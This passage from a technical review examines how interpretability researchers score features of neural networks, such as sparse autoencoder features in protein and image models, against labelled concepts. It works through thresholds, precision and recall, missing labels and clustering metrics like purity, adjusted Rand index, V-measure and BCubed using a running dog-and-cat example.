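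An IoU of 0.04 is not as low as it sounds, because the percentile limits how high the score can go. If a unit fires on 0.5% of pixels and a concept covers 5% of them, the IoU cannot exceed 0.1, even if every pixel the unit fires on shows the concept. For a concept that covers more than 12.5% of pixels, or less than 0.02%, no unit can reach 0.04. These limits are approximate because the share of pixels a unit fires on varies with the images counted. Bau and colleagues report that other IoU cutoffs changed the number of detectors but not the order of the networks they compared.

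They also asked raters whether the labels described the image patches that activated each unit most. In the last convolutional layer of one network, raters accepted 71% of the labels, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Since raters saw only the strongest activations, this test measures something close to precision and provides little information about recall.

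Percentile cutoffs can fail on sparse features. If a feature is zero on 99.7% of inputs, the cutoff for the top 0.5% is also zero. A rule that counts every value at or above the cutoff then treats the feature as firing on every input.

A third option is to fit the cutoff. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) trained sparse autoencoders on ESM-2, a language model that reads proteins as strings of amino acids. Simon and Zou compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a curated database of protein annotations. They divided each feature by its largest value over 50,000 proteins, so that it ran from 0 to 1. For each feature-concept pair, they tried cutoffs of 0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 and kept the one with the highest F1. They made these choices on 25,000 proteins and then computed F1 on another 25,000, because the highest of several scores tends to be an overestimate. Up to 2,548 features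 per layer had an F1 above 0.5 with some concept in both halves, compared with at most 46 of the model's own neurons.

Later work on proteins also tries several cutoffs but changes the details. *ProtSAE* (2025) searches eight cutoffs, five of them between 0 and 0.2. The finer spacing at the low end can matter because dividing by the maximum makes the scale depend on a single protein. If one outlier is ten times as strong as a feature's usual response, the usual response becomes 0.1, and in the InterPLM grid only a cutoff of zero would count it as firing. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee, 2026) also sweeps a grid of cutoffs when it compares features with yes-or-no labels.

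A score with a fitted cutoff measures whether the feature picks out the concept above some activation level, whereas a score with a cutoff of zero measures whether the feature being on at all indicates the concept. If the cutoff is fitted for each feature-concept pair, feature D can be a perfect dog feature at a cutoff of 2 and a perfect pet feature at 0. Someone who reads a list of active features and takes each one as a sign of its concept needs the score at zero, but someone building a detector can use the fitted score if the cutoff is reported with it.

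### L0 and probes that learn a threshold

An autoencoder's L0, the average number of features active per input, acts somewhat like a threshold shared by all its features. Raising L0 lets weaker activations through. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained autoencoders with L0 values from 15 to 45 on their synthetic data, where an average of 34 true directions are active per input. As L0 rose, recall went up and precision went down. No design had a mean F1 above about 0.88 at any L0. Logistic regression, trained with labels on the same activation vectors, reached a mean F1 of 0.974 for the 4,096 most frequent directions, so the vectors contained most of the information needed for detection.

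Weak activations appear to cause much of the difficulty. When the researchers made the strength of the true directions more variable, the autoencoders recovered those directions more accurately, but F1 fell for every design. They attribute the drop to weak firings, which are hard to distinguish from the noise created by overlapping directions. If two autoencoders have different L0 values, a difference in their F1 scores therefore partly reflects how readily their features fire.

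Many benchmarks don't measure this difference because they use probes. In sparse probing, one of the tests in SAEBench, a logistic regression is trained to detect a concept from the values of k features. With a single feature z, it predicts that the concept is present when wz + b > 0. If w is positive, this is the same as z > −b/w, so training the probe also sets a threshold.

If a feature has a value of 5 on all 100 dogs and 0.5 on 400 other inputs, counting any positive value as firing gives a precision of 0.2, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.33. A probe with a threshold between 0.5 and 5 makes no errors. A probe can't separate the dogs from the other 400 inputs if the feature fires just as strongly on both, but it removes the penalty for any amount of weak firing.

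Chanin found signs of this in synthetic autoencoders. For most designs, F1 on raw firing declined beyond a certain L0, while the mean correlation coefficient, which measures how closely the learned directions match the true ones, stayed high. With 16 features per probe, accuracy at detecting single true directions had a rank correlation of 0.49 with the mean correlation coefficient and −0.22 with F1. With one feature per probe, the correlations were 0.70 and 0.31. Chanin does not consider this a defect, since recovering the right directions is a legitimate goal. Still, a good probing result is weak evidence about what an active feature indicates. The test at 16 features also could do little to rank good autoencoders, because nearly all the trained ones scored above 0.99.

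### Balanced test sets

Chanin's probing tasks use test sets with equal numbers of positives and negatives, up to 1,500 of each. On such a set, accuracy equals balanced accuracy and has the same weakness on rare concepts. Precision and F1 can be just as misleading on a balanced set.

Consider a feature that fires on 90% of inputs with a concept and 5% of inputs without it. Its precision depends on the prevalence p:

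precision = 0.9p / [0.9p + 0.05(1 − p)]

| Prevalence in the test set | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (balanced) | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The feature behaves identically in every row. At 1% prevalence, 100,000 inputs contain 1,000 with the concept, and the feature fires on 900 of them. It also fires on 4,950 of the 99,000 without it. To reach a precision of even 0.5, it would have to fire on fewer than 1% of these negatives.

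This formula can convert a balanced result if the recall, the false-positive rate and the real prevalence are known, but a balanced test set is often too small to measure the false-positive rate precisely enough. Suppose a concept occurs in one input in 1,000, and a feature has a recall of 0.9 and fires on 0.1% of negatives. Its precision in the full data is 0.47. Among 1,500 negatives it would fire 1.5 times on average, and about one test set in five would contain no false positives, giving the feature a precision of 1. Adding many more negatives fixes this without more examples of the concept.

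### Top-and-random sampling

Unlike balanced sets, which select inputs by label, top-and-random sampling selects them by the feature's activation. This saves effort when a person or a language model has to judge every input. Oikarinen and colleagues tested a version with 25 inputs from the 0.2% that activate the feature most and another 25 chosen at random.

Pearson correlation passes the extra-labels test for overly broad concepts with ordinary sampling but fails it with top-and-random sampling. Oikarinen and colleagues explain that oversampling the inputs that activate the feature most strongly makes correlation behave more like the feature's precision as a detector, which is the share of those inputs that carry the concept.

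For example, suppose a concept appears in one input in 1,000 and a feature fires on exactly those inputs. The extra-labels test doubles the number of labeled inputs by adding the label to others at random. The feature does not fire on these added inputs, and about 39 in 40 random samples of 25 inputs contain none of them, so the score usually stays the same. Removing half of the correct labels is much easier to detect, because many of the inputs that strongly activate the feature lose their label.

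This bias favors overly broad explanations. If a feature responds only to golden retrievers, "dog" fits all its top inputs, and the few random inputs will rarely include a poodle to expose the mistake. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is why Huang and colleagues found low F1 scores for neuron explanations that had scored very well with top-and-random sampling. Weighting each input by how many others it represents would correct the bias, but with only 25 random inputs the result would be very noisy.

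### Tokens, sentences, pixels and regions

Features and labels often apply to different units. A language-model feature has a value for each token, while a label such as "mentions a dog" may apply to a whole sentence. If every token inherits the sentence's label, a feature that fires only on the word "dog", once per 20-token sentence, has a recall of 0.05. If the feature counts as firing on a sentence when it fires on any of its tokens, recall is 1.

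The second rule also produces more false alarms. If errors are independent, a feature that fires wrongly on 0.5% of tokens will fire on about 9.5% of 20-token sentences without the concept. When 1% of sentences contain the concept, the feature's precision is below 0.1.

Simon and Zou met the same problem with protein domains, which are stretches of a protein, often hundreds of amino acids long. One of their features fires on two specific positions in the tyrosine recombinase domain. In the test set it fired in all 45 of these domains and nowhere else, so its precision was 1, but its recall per amino acid was only 0.011. They therefore computed precision per amino acid and recall per domain, counting a domain as found if the feature fired on at least one amino acid in it. This raised the feature's recall to 1 and its F1 from 0.02 to 1.

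This rule is reasonable if the aim is to find features related to a domain, but it makes high recall easy to achieve. A feature that fires at random on 1% of amino acids will fire at least once in a 300-amino-acid domain about 95% of the time. If such domains cover a fifth of all amino acids, the feature's F1 is 0.33, compared with 0.02 under ordinary recall. Excluding bad matches therefore depends almost entirely on precision, which seems to have been enough in Simon and Zou's case. When they shuffled the weights of ESM-2 and trained new autoencoders on the result, no feature matched a Swiss-Prot concept such as a domain or binding site, though hundreds matched single types of amino acid.

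A perfect score under the one-hit rule also doesn't show that a feature represents the whole region. Coarse labels can cover features that do quite different things. Setlur and colleagues describe four features that were all labeled with the same domain, found in certain enzymes, but fired on different parts of it. When the features fired on the same protein, they did not overlap in 80.6% of cases.

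Mixing two units also means that precision and recall no longer come from the same table of counts, so the formula for converting F1 to IoU does not apply. Scores also aren't comparable across papers that use different rules. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adopts recall per domain and reports that, in a large version of ESM-2, 233 of 476 concepts have a feature with an F1 above 0.5. *ProtSAE* cites the same work for its F1 but defines recall in the ordinary way, as true positives divided by all positives. A feature like the one for tyrosine recombinase would score near the top under one rule and near the bottom under the other.

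The unit also changes what an unrelated feature would score. Setlur and colleagues found that features fire on about 1% of the residues in a protein, so random guesses about where a feature fires have an AUPRC of around 0.01. When they asked only whether a feature fires anywhere in a protein, the median F1 for shuffled data was about 0.5, so an F1 of 0.55 would be close to chance.

For images, counting pixels tests whether the feature responds in the right place. A feature for water could match "duck" fairly well if one counts whole images, because ducks are often photographed on ponds, but it would match poorly if one counts pixels. Adding up pixels over a dataset biases the score toward objects that fill more of the image, so one close-up of a dog can outweigh dozens of dogs in the distance.

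### Missing labels

Most datasets label some of the places where a concept occurs and leave the rest blank. If blanks count as negatives, a feature gets a false positive whenever it fires on an unlabeled occurrence of the concept.

Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary*, measured how large this effect can be. They trained probes on a protein structure prediction model to detect residues in a helix or a strand, two common local shapes of the protein chain. For labels they used either Swiss-Prot, which marks only experimentally characterized regions, or DSSP, a program that assigns a shape to every residue from the protein's three-dimensional structure.

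| | F1 with DSSP labels | F1 with Swiss-Prot labels | "False positives" that DSSP confirms | Share of all unlabeled residues with this shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helix | 0.85 | 0.41 | 90% | 36% |
| Strand | 0.83 | 0.33 | 61% | 10% |

The two sets of labels covered different numbers of proteins, so the F1 scores alone would not prove that missing labels caused the gap. In the more direct check of the false positives, nine in ten apparent helix errors were actually helices, but about four in ten apparent strand errors were real.

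Simon and Zou used features to find missing labels. One feature fires on a single position in a motif called the Nudix box. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the Swiss-Prot label for this motif, and according to another database, the remaining protein contains the motif too.

Jedryszek and colleagues describe scores measured against sparse labels as lower bounds, as does *RumiFold* (2026), which compares the features of a protein-folding language model with Swiss-Prot. Measured precision is a lower bound, because filling in a missing label can only turn a false positive into a true one, but measured recall and F1 can be too high. Suppose a concept occurs in 100 inputs, annotators labeled only the ten most obvious, and a feature fires on just those ten. Its measured F1 is 1, but its real F1 is 0.18. The scores are lower bounds if labels are missing at random, which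 they rarely are.

A score can sometimes exclude inputs that were never labeled for the relevant kind of concept. The dataset in *Network Dissection* combines several collections, some of which have no labels for objects or for textures. When Bau and colleagues score a unit against an object, they count only images that have at least one object label. This excludes images that nobody checked for objects, but it doesn't correct for objects that an annotator missed in a labeled image, such as a dog in a street scene.

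Otherwise, one can check a sample of the false positives by hand or against a second source. If 45 of the 50 extra inputs on which feature C fires turned out to show cats, its precision would rise from 0.50 to 0.95. Its recall would still be uncertain, because the 900 inputs on which C does not fire might also contain unlabeled cats. Finding those requires checking a random sample of these inputs, and if a concept is present in only one input in 1,000, a sample of thousands may contain only a handful of cases.

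## Purity, Rand index and mutual information: what they compute and assume

An F1 score describes one feature and one concept, while a clustering score is a single number that compares two partitions of the inputs. One partition consists of the classes, which come from the labels, and the other consists of the clusters, which here come from the features. The features in the running example form a partition if we leave out D and put the inputs that activate none of the remaining features into a fourth cluster.

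| | A | B | C | No feature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dog** | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| **Cat** | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| **Neither** | 0 | 0 | 50 | 800 | 850 |
| **Total** | 60 | 40 | 100 | 800 | 1,000 |

Two variants help show what each score responds to. In the "merged" variant, one feature fires on all 100 dogs, so clusters A and B become one. In the "lost" variant, the autoencoder has no dog feature, and the dogs join the 800 inputs in the last cluster.

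### Purity and inverse purity

Purity gives each cluster the label of its commonest class and counts how many inputs that label fits:

purity = (sum over clusters of the size of the commonest class) / all inputs

Purity here is (60 + 40 + 50 + 800)/1,000 = 0.95. Amigó, Gonzalo and colleagues (2009), in *A comparison of Extrinsic Clustering Evaluation Metrics based on Formal Constraints*, express purity as the average of each cluster's precision for the class it fits best, weighted by cluster size. Inverse purity swaps the roles of classes and clusters. The most dogs in any one cluster is 60, all 50 cats are in one cluster, and the most "neither" inputs in any one cluster is 800, so inverse purity is (60 + 50 + 800)/1,000 = 0.91.

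Purity is trivially 1 when every input has its own cluster, and inverse purity is trivially 1 when all inputs share one cluster. Purity also can't fall below the share of the largest class, which is 0.85 in the example, so a purity of 0.95 is two thirds of the way from the worst possible value to the best.

A common compromise, the clustering F-measure, finds the cluster with the highest F1 for each class and averages these scores, weighted by class size. Only the best cluster for each class counts, so the score doesn't depend on how the rest of the class is clustered. Rosenberg and Hirschberg (2007) call this weakness the "problem of matching" in *V-Measure*. In their example, two clusterings both put three of every five members of a class into its matched cluster. One scatters the remaining members over many clusters and the other keeps them together, but both get the same F-measure.

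### The Rand index

Pair-counting scores ask of every pair of inputs whether the two partitions agree about keeping them together. The example has 499,500 pairs:

- 324,600 are together in both partitions.
- 130,000 are apart in both.
- 2,500 share a cluster but not a class. These are the cats paired with the 50 other inputs in cluster C.
- 42,400 share a class but not a cluster. Of these, 2,400 pair a dog in A with a dog in B, and 40,000 pair an unlabeled input in C with one in the last cluster.

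The Rand index is the share of pairs of inputs on which the partitions agree, here (324,600 + 130,000)/499,500 = 0.91. Putting all 1,000 inputs in one cluster would score 0.73, so 0.91 is less impressive than it looks.

Hubert and Arabie (1985), in *Comparing partitions*, introduced the adjusted Rand index, which corrects for this:

adjusted Rand = (S − E) / (M − E)

S is the number of pairs that are together in both partitions. E is the expected value of S when the inputs are shuffled at random and group sizes stay fixed, which is (same-class pairs × same-cluster pairs)/all pairs. M is the average of the numbers of same-class and same-cluster pairs. In the example, E is about 240,332 and M is 347,050, so the index is 0.79. A random shuffle scores 0 on average, and a perfect clustering scores 1.

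### Mutual information and its relatives

Information-theoretic scores measure how much uncertainty about an input's class remains once its cluster is known. The uncertainty about the class is its entropy,

H(class) = −Σ P(class) × log₂ P(class)

which is 0.75 bits in the example. Knowing the cluster removes all of it except in cluster C, where the input is equally likely to be a cat or not. That is one bit of uncertainty for a tenth of the inputs, so the conditional entropy H(class | cluster) is 0.10 bits. Mutual information is the difference, 0.65 bits.

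Mutual information has no fixed maximum, so researchers usually divide it by some combination of the two entropies. With the arithmetic mean of H(class) and H(cluster), normalized mutual information is 0.73. With the geometric mean it is 0.74, with the larger entropy 0.64 and with the smaller 0.87. A published value is hard to interpret unless the paper states which one it uses. Vinh, Epps and Bailey (2010), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison*, study these variants together with a correction for chance. The corrected version, adjusted mutual information, has the same form as the adjusted Rand index:

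adjusted mutual information = (I − expected I) / (mean entropy − expected I)

where I is the mutual information and the expectation again comes from random shuffles. With 1,000 inputs and four clusters, the expected value is only about 0.004 bits, so the correction lowers the score by less than 0.002. It matters more when there are many clusters and few inputs in each.

Rosenberg and Hirschberg split the question in two. Homogeneity is high when each cluster contains a single class, and completeness is high when each class sits in a single cluster:

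homogeneity = 1 − H(class | cluster) / H(class)

completeness = 1 − H(cluster | class) / H(cluster)

These are 0.87 and 0.64 in the example. V-measure is their harmonic mean, with an optional weight like the β in F-beta. With equal weights, it equals normalized mutual information with the arithmetic mean, so the two names often refer to the same number. Unlike the F-measure, V-measure depends on the whole table. The two clusterings with the same F-measure have V-measures of 0.14 and 0.39.

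Variation of information adds the two conditional entropies, H(class | cluster) + H(cluster | class), without normalizing. It is a distance, so 0 is perfect, and the example scores 0.47 bits. Meila (2007), in *Comparing clusterings*, shows that it obeys the triangle inequality and is convexly additive, meaning that splitting a cluster adds the distance measured within that cluster times the cluster's share of the inputs. Splitting the dogs 60 to 40 adds 0.97 bits per dog, and dogs are a tenth of the inputs, so the total distance rises by 0.097 bits however the other 900 inputs are arranged. The maximum distance, log₂ of the number of inputs, grows with the dataset. Meila proves that no bounded criterion, such as a score between 0 and 1, can both be convexly additive and respect the ordering of partitions from coarse to fine.

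### BCubed

BCubed computes precision and recall for each input, then averages each over all inputs. An input's precision is the fraction of its cluster that has the same class, and its recall is the fraction of its class that is in the same cluster. Both fractions count the input itself.

A dog in A has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.6. A cat has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. Averaged over the whole example, precision is 0.95 and recall is 0.86, and their harmonic mean, BCubed F1, is 0.90. Pair-counting scores weight each cluster by the square of its size, whereas BCubed weights every input equally.

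### How the large unlabeled group hides splitting

The table below adds a baseline in which all inputs share one cluster.

| Score | Original | Dogs merged | Dog features lost | One cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Inverse purity | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Rand index | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Adjusted Rand index | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Normalized mutual information, V-measure | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
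| Homogeneity | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| Completeness | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Variation of information (bits, lower is better) | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| BCubed F1 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Merging the two halves of the dog concept completely repairs the splitting, but it leaves purity unchanged, raises normalized mutual information by 0.05, and raises the adjusted Rand index by only 0.01. All three scores fall clearly when the dog features disappear.

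The 850 inputs with neither label cause most of this, because they supply 98% of all same-class pairs. Splitting the dogs separates 2,400 pairs, whereas feature C separates 40,000 by firing on 50 of the 850 unlabeled inputs. The adjusted Rand index therefore mostly measures whether the features avoid firing on unlabeled inputs. Losing the dog features lowers the index a lot for the same reason, because it puts 100 dogs in a cluster with 800 other inputs and creates 80,000 wrong pairs.

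Treating "neither" as a class is also questionable because two photographs with no dog or cat in them may have nothing in common. A feature that fires on 50 of the "neither" photographs may match a concept that nobody labeled, but the clustering scores count this as an error.

Dropping the unlabeled inputs does not solve the problem. On the 150 dogs and cats alone, the adjusted Rand index is 0.58 for the original clusters and 1 after merging A and B, so the score now clearly reflects the split. But dropping those inputs also removes C's 50 false positives, and the lost variant scores 1 too. Without a dog feature, the dogs are the only inputs on which no feature fires, so this leftover cluster matches the dog class perfectly.

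### Four constraints on a good score

Amigó and colleagues proposed four constraints as a principled way to choose among these scores. Each constraint describes two clusterings and requires the score to be strictly better for one of them.

1. **Homogeneity.** Splitting a cluster that mixes two classes into two pure clusters must raise the score.
2. **Completeness.** Merging two clusters that contain only the same class must raise the score.
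3. **Rag bag.** Adding a stray input to a cluster that is already a jumble must be better than adding it to a clean one. People often want a "miscellaneous" group, and a little more disorder does less harm there.
4. **Size versus quantity.** Separating one input from a large class must be better than breaking up many small classes. For example, removing one member from a class of five is better than splitting four classes of two.

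To check these intuitions, Amigó and colleagues showed eight volunteers pairs of clusterings of Spanish news headlines and asked which was better. Each constraint received 40 judgments, of which 36 to 40 agreed with it. This is fairly good support, though they call the test limited because it used few people and one type of material.

| Score | Homogeneity | Completeness | Rag bag | Size versus quantity |
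|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | yes | no | no | no |
| Inverse purity | no | no | no | yes |
| Rand, adjusted Rand | yes | yes | no | no |
| Mutual information | yes | no | no | no |
| V-measure, variation of information | yes | yes | no | yes |
| BCubed F1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Pair-counting scores fail the last constraint because removing one input from a class of five separates four pairs, and so does splitting four classes of two, so both errors get the same score. BCubed recall penalizes the second more. In the first case, four inputs each lose a fifth of their recall and one loses four fifths, for a total loss of 1.6. In the second, eight inputs each lose half, for a total loss of 4.

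The rag-bag constraint, which requires a stray input to lower the score more in a clean cluster than in a mixed one, is the hardest to meet. Pair-counting scores fail it because adding a stray input to a cluster of n others creates n wrong pairs, whether or not the cluster was clean. Entropy-based scores fail it too, because the increase in disorder, weighted by cluster size, depends only on n. BCubed meets the constraint. Adding the stray input to a clean cluster of four lowers the summed precision by 1.6, compared with 1 for a cluster of four unrelated inputs.

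On this basis, Amigó and colleagues recommend BCubed for general use, but the constraints do not address agreement by chance. In the table of worked values, putting everything in one cluster has a BCubed F1 of 0.85, while the variant without dog features has 0.83, even though it separates the cats from most of the other inputs. The adjusted Rand index ranks the variant higher. BCubed scores are therefore hard to interpret without a baseline when one class is very large.

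Rosenberg and Hirschberg also compared scores on seven formal properties, most of which concern how a score should change as errors or useless clusters accumulate. In their simulations, only V-measure, variation of information and one other entropy-based score satisfied all seven every time. The Rand index and the F-measure sometimes failed to drop when the number of noise clusters increased. The comparison did not include BCubed or the rag-bag property.

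### Three families and one idea of entropy

Purity, pair counting and mutual information look like unrelated ideas, but Tiffeau-Mayer (2026), in *External Clustering Validation by the Homogeneity-Parsimony Trade-Off*, derives all three from generalized entropies. The Rényi entropy of order α is

H_α = log(Σ P^α) / (1 − α)

where the sum runs over the groups and P is each group's share of the inputs. As α grows, the largest groups count for more. The limit α → 1 is ordinary Shannon entropy, which leads to mutual information and V-measure. The value α = 2 uses ΣP², the probability that two random inputs come from the same group, and leads to pair counting. In the limit α → ∞, only the largest group matters, which leads to purity.

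This helps explain the worked values. The unlabeled class has 85% of the inputs but 98% of the sum of squares, so pair-counting scores depend on it more heavily than mutual information does. A generalized entropy has several possible conditional versions, and Tiffeau-Mayer picks the one that reproduces the familiar score in each family, so the scores do not all come from a single formula with an adjustable parameter. Romano, Vinh and colleagues (2016), in *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures*, had already used a related entropy to link pair counting with Shannon-based scores. They remark that there is little guidance on when to use the adjusted Rand index or adjusted mutual information, so people often report both.

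In each family, Tiffeau-Mayer defines one score for homogeneity and one for parsimony, which means not splitting a class more than necessary. Both scores run from 0 for the worst possible clustering of the given classes to 1 for the best.

| Family | Score | Original | Dogs merged | Dog features lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy | Homogeneity | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.26 |
| | Parsimony | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
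| Largest group | Normalized purity | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| | Normalized inverse purity | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Pairs | Specificity | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| | Sensitivity | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Normalized purity rescales purity so that its minimum is 0. Specificity is the share of different-class pairs that the clustering puts in different clusters, and sensitivity is the share of same-class pairs that it puts in the same cluster.

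In all three families, merging the dogs improves only the parsimony score, and losing the dog feature lowers only homogeneity. A single number such as the adjusted Rand index can't distinguish the two types of error. Normalized purity also shows the problem with matching. Without dog features it is 0, as if the clustering contained no information, although cluster C still holds every cat. The cats are not a majority in C, so gathering them there doesn't raise purity.

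### Why completeness can rise when clusters fragment

The original clusters have a completeness of 0.64 and the lost variant only 0.42, even though completeness is supposed to be high when classes stay whole. The lost variant puts all dogs in one cluster, while the original splits them between two, and no class is more intact in the original.

Completeness is 1 minus the ratio H(cluster | class) / H(cluster). It is higher for the original than for the lost variant because the denominator grows proportionally more than the numerator. H(cluster | class) rises from 0.27 to 0.37 bits because the original splits the dogs between two clusters, while H(cluster) rises from 0.47 to 1.02 bits because the original has more clusters of more varied sizes.

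Parsimony uses a denominator that does not depend on the clustering:

parsimony = 1 − H(cluster | class) / (log N − H(class))

N is the number of inputs, and log N − H(class) is the value of H(cluster | class) when every input has its own cluster. Tiffeau-Mayer proves that with this definition, splitting clusters can never raise parsimony or lower homogeneity. In the example, moving the dogs out of the large cluster into two clusters of their own lowers parsimony from 0.970 to 0.960 and raises homogeneity from 0.26 to 0.87.

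Replacing completeness with parsimony in the harmonic mean can reverse a ranking. In a small example by Tiffeau-Mayer, a clustering that gives every point its own cluster has a V-measure of 0.56, compared with 0.23 for a much simpler clustering. With parsimony, the scores become 0 and 0.30. For single-input clusters, the effect is weaker in large datasets because their completeness is H(class)/log N, which is only 0.08 for the 1,000 inputs of the running example.

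Rosenberg and Hirschberg are less concerned about having many clusters. When they clustered spoken words by type of pitch accent, V-measure kept rising beyond about 30 clusters because homogeneity increased and completeness stayed roughly stable. They consider this intuitively right, since one criterion improves and the other does not get worse. But the denominator of completeness grows with the number of clusters, so the classes may have become more fragmented even though completeness did not fall.

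Realistic clusterings tend to have parsimony scores near 1 because the worst case is so extreme. Splitting the dogs lowers the score by only 0.01. Parsimony also rises with the size of the dataset. With a million inputs in the same proportions, the original clusters would score 0.98 instead of 0.96. Parsimony is therefore more useful for comparing clusterings of the same data than as an absolute score.

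Tiffeau-Mayer recommends plotting homogeneity against parsimony, much like a detector's ROC curve, and discarding any clustering that another beats on both. On images of handwritten digits, the adjusted mutual information of k-means clusterings stayed near 0.5 as the number of clusters grew from 8 to 100, while homogeneity rose markedly and parsimony fell. The nearly constant score therefore did not reflect a large change in the type of error. How much fragmentation to accept is a separate decision. Tiffeau-Mayer designed parsimony for cases where any structure finer than the labels is unwanted, and notes that other criteria may be better for finding real subtypes within a class, such as lowercase and capital L.

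### When inputs belong to several groups

All the scores so far require each input to be in exactly one cluster and one class, which is seldom true of real features and concepts. Assigning each input to its most strongly active feature produces a partition, but the result then depends on activation strengths. Suppose we add feature D back to the example, and it is the strongest feature on every dog and cat. Its cluster contains all 150 of them, C keeps only the 50 unlabeled inputs, and A and B are empty. Purity is 0.95, the adjusted Rand index is 0.79 and normalized mutual information is 0.75. These scores are almost the same as for the original clusters, even though dogs and cats now share a cluster and the features that distinguish them are left out of the evaluation.

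Several scores accept overlapping groups directly.

**The Omega index** generalizes the adjusted Rand index. For each pair of inputs, it compares the number of clusters they share with the number of classes they share, and counts the pair as correct only if the two numbers are equal. It then corrects for chance:

Omega = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For non-overlapping groups, this index equals the adjusted Rand index. When groups overlap, it counts a pair as correct only if the two items share as many features as labels, which can give odd results. With all four features and the labels "dog" and "cat", two dogs in A share two features, A and D, but only one label, so the pair counts as an error. A dog in A and a dog in B share only D, so that pair counts as correct. The index is 0.40 with D and 0.55 without it. An autoencoder with several correct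 features for the same concept would score lower for the same reason.

In *Accuracy Evaluation of Overlapping and Multi-resolution Clustering Algorithms on Large Datasets*, Lutov, Khayati and Cudré-Mauroux (2019) give an example in which the index is 0 for two clusterings, although one is clearly better. Both score 0 because no pair of inputs shares exactly the right number of groups in either clustering. They propose a softer version that gives partial credit. Both versions fail the rag-bag and size-versus-quantity constraints, as the adjusted Rand index does. Both also take time proportional to the square of the number of inputs, and a million tokens form about 500 billion pairs. Horta and Campello (2015) developed another chance-corrected measure for overlapping and fuzzy groups that also equals the adjusted Rand index on ordinary partitions.

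**Overlapping mutual information** turns every group into a separate yes-or-no variable. Emmons, Kobourov and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of Network Clustering Algorithms and Cluster Quality Metrics at Scale*, describe the most widely used version:

1. For each class, find the cluster that leaves the least uncertainty about whether an input belongs to the class. A further rule prevents a match between a group and its complement.
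2. Divide the remaining uncertainty by the class's own entropy, and average over all classes.
3. Do the same for each cluster, using the classes.
4. Subtract the mean of the two averages from 1.

This amounts to matching each group with its best partner, using entropy in place of F1. It gives every group equal weight, so a rare concept counts as much as a common one. That helps when one class is huge, but the score can't be compared with the standard one. Even for the original four clusters, which don't overlap, it is 0.60 instead of 0.73. Emmons and colleagues tested both scores on artificial networks with up to a million nodes and concluded that one cannot assume they differ only slightly, as earlier work had. Lutov and colleagues also warn against comparing them, and describe a different generalization that is compatible with the standard version.

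**Average F1** takes the best F1 for each class across all clusters and for each cluster across all classes, then averages the two directions. Lutov and colleagues found a way to compute it in time proportional to the number of inputs, which makes it practical for very large datasets. They also point out that if the clusters include every possible combination of inputs, each class has a perfect match, so the score is above 0.5 even though nearly all of the clusters are useless. A very large dictionary of features can inflate the score in the same way to some extent. Replacing the arithmetic mean of the two directions with a harmonic mean fixes this problem.

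**Extended BCubed**, from Amigó and colleagues, compares how many groups two inputs share, but gives partial credit:

pair precision = min(shared clusters, shared classes) / shared clusters

pair recall = min(shared clusters, shared classes) / shared classes

An input's precision is the average over all inputs that share a cluster with it, and its recall is the average over all inputs that share a class with it. On ordinary partitions, this gives the original BCubed.

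If we leave out inputs for which these averages are undefined, features A, B and C have a precision of 0.63 and a recall of 0.68. Adding D raises recall to 1, since any two dogs now share a feature. But precision falls to 0.28, because D puts dogs together with cats and duplicates the groups that A, B and C had already formed. BCubed F1 drops from 0.65 to 0.43.

Amigó and colleagues tested the measure on a 2007 competition to group web pages containing the same personal name by the person they refer to. A page can mention several people with that name, so groups may overlap. They entered a deliberately useless solution that put all pages in one cluster and also gave each page its own cluster. The large cluster made inverse purity perfect and the single-page clusters raised purity, so the solution came second when the two scores were combined. It came last on BCubed precision. The equivalent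 for an autoencoder would be one feature that fires on every input plus a separate feature for each input.

Extended BCubed can give a perfect score to a wrong clustering. It uses only the number of groups each pair of items shares, and when groups overlap without forming a hierarchy, different arrangements can produce the same number for every pair. Amigó and colleagues constructed such a case with three items, but consider it unlikely in practice because building one requires knowing the correct answer. The computing time again grows with the square of the group size. Creusefond, Largillier and Peyronnet (2015), in *On the evaluation potential of quality functions in community detection*, reduced it by averaging over a sample of 5,000 items. This kept the error below 0.02 with 95% confidence, and the errors they observed were around 0.0001.

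## How interpretability research has borrowed clustering scores

Scoring one feature at a time avoids the overlap problem. The inputs on which the feature fires serve as a single cluster, regardless of which other clusters they belong to. Several interpretability papers use this approach and call the result purity, but the term refers to at least five different calculations.

### Purity among the strongest activations

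Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025), in *SPARC*, trained an autoencoder whose features work across two image models and a text model. To test whether a feature responds to one kind of thing, they ranked test images by its activation, took the top N, and found the commonest label among them:

label purity = top-N images with the commonest label / N

In detection terms, each feature's score is its precision for its best-fitting label, with the firing threshold set just low enough to admit N images. The overall score is the average over all active features.

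Purity depends heavily on N, the number of top images counted. For one of the image models, average purity was 0.80 with the top 10 images, 0.64 with the top 100 and 0.53 with no cutoff. Similarly, if feature D has a value of 3 on dogs and 1 on cats, its purity is 1 for any N up to 100 but 0.67 when N is 150.

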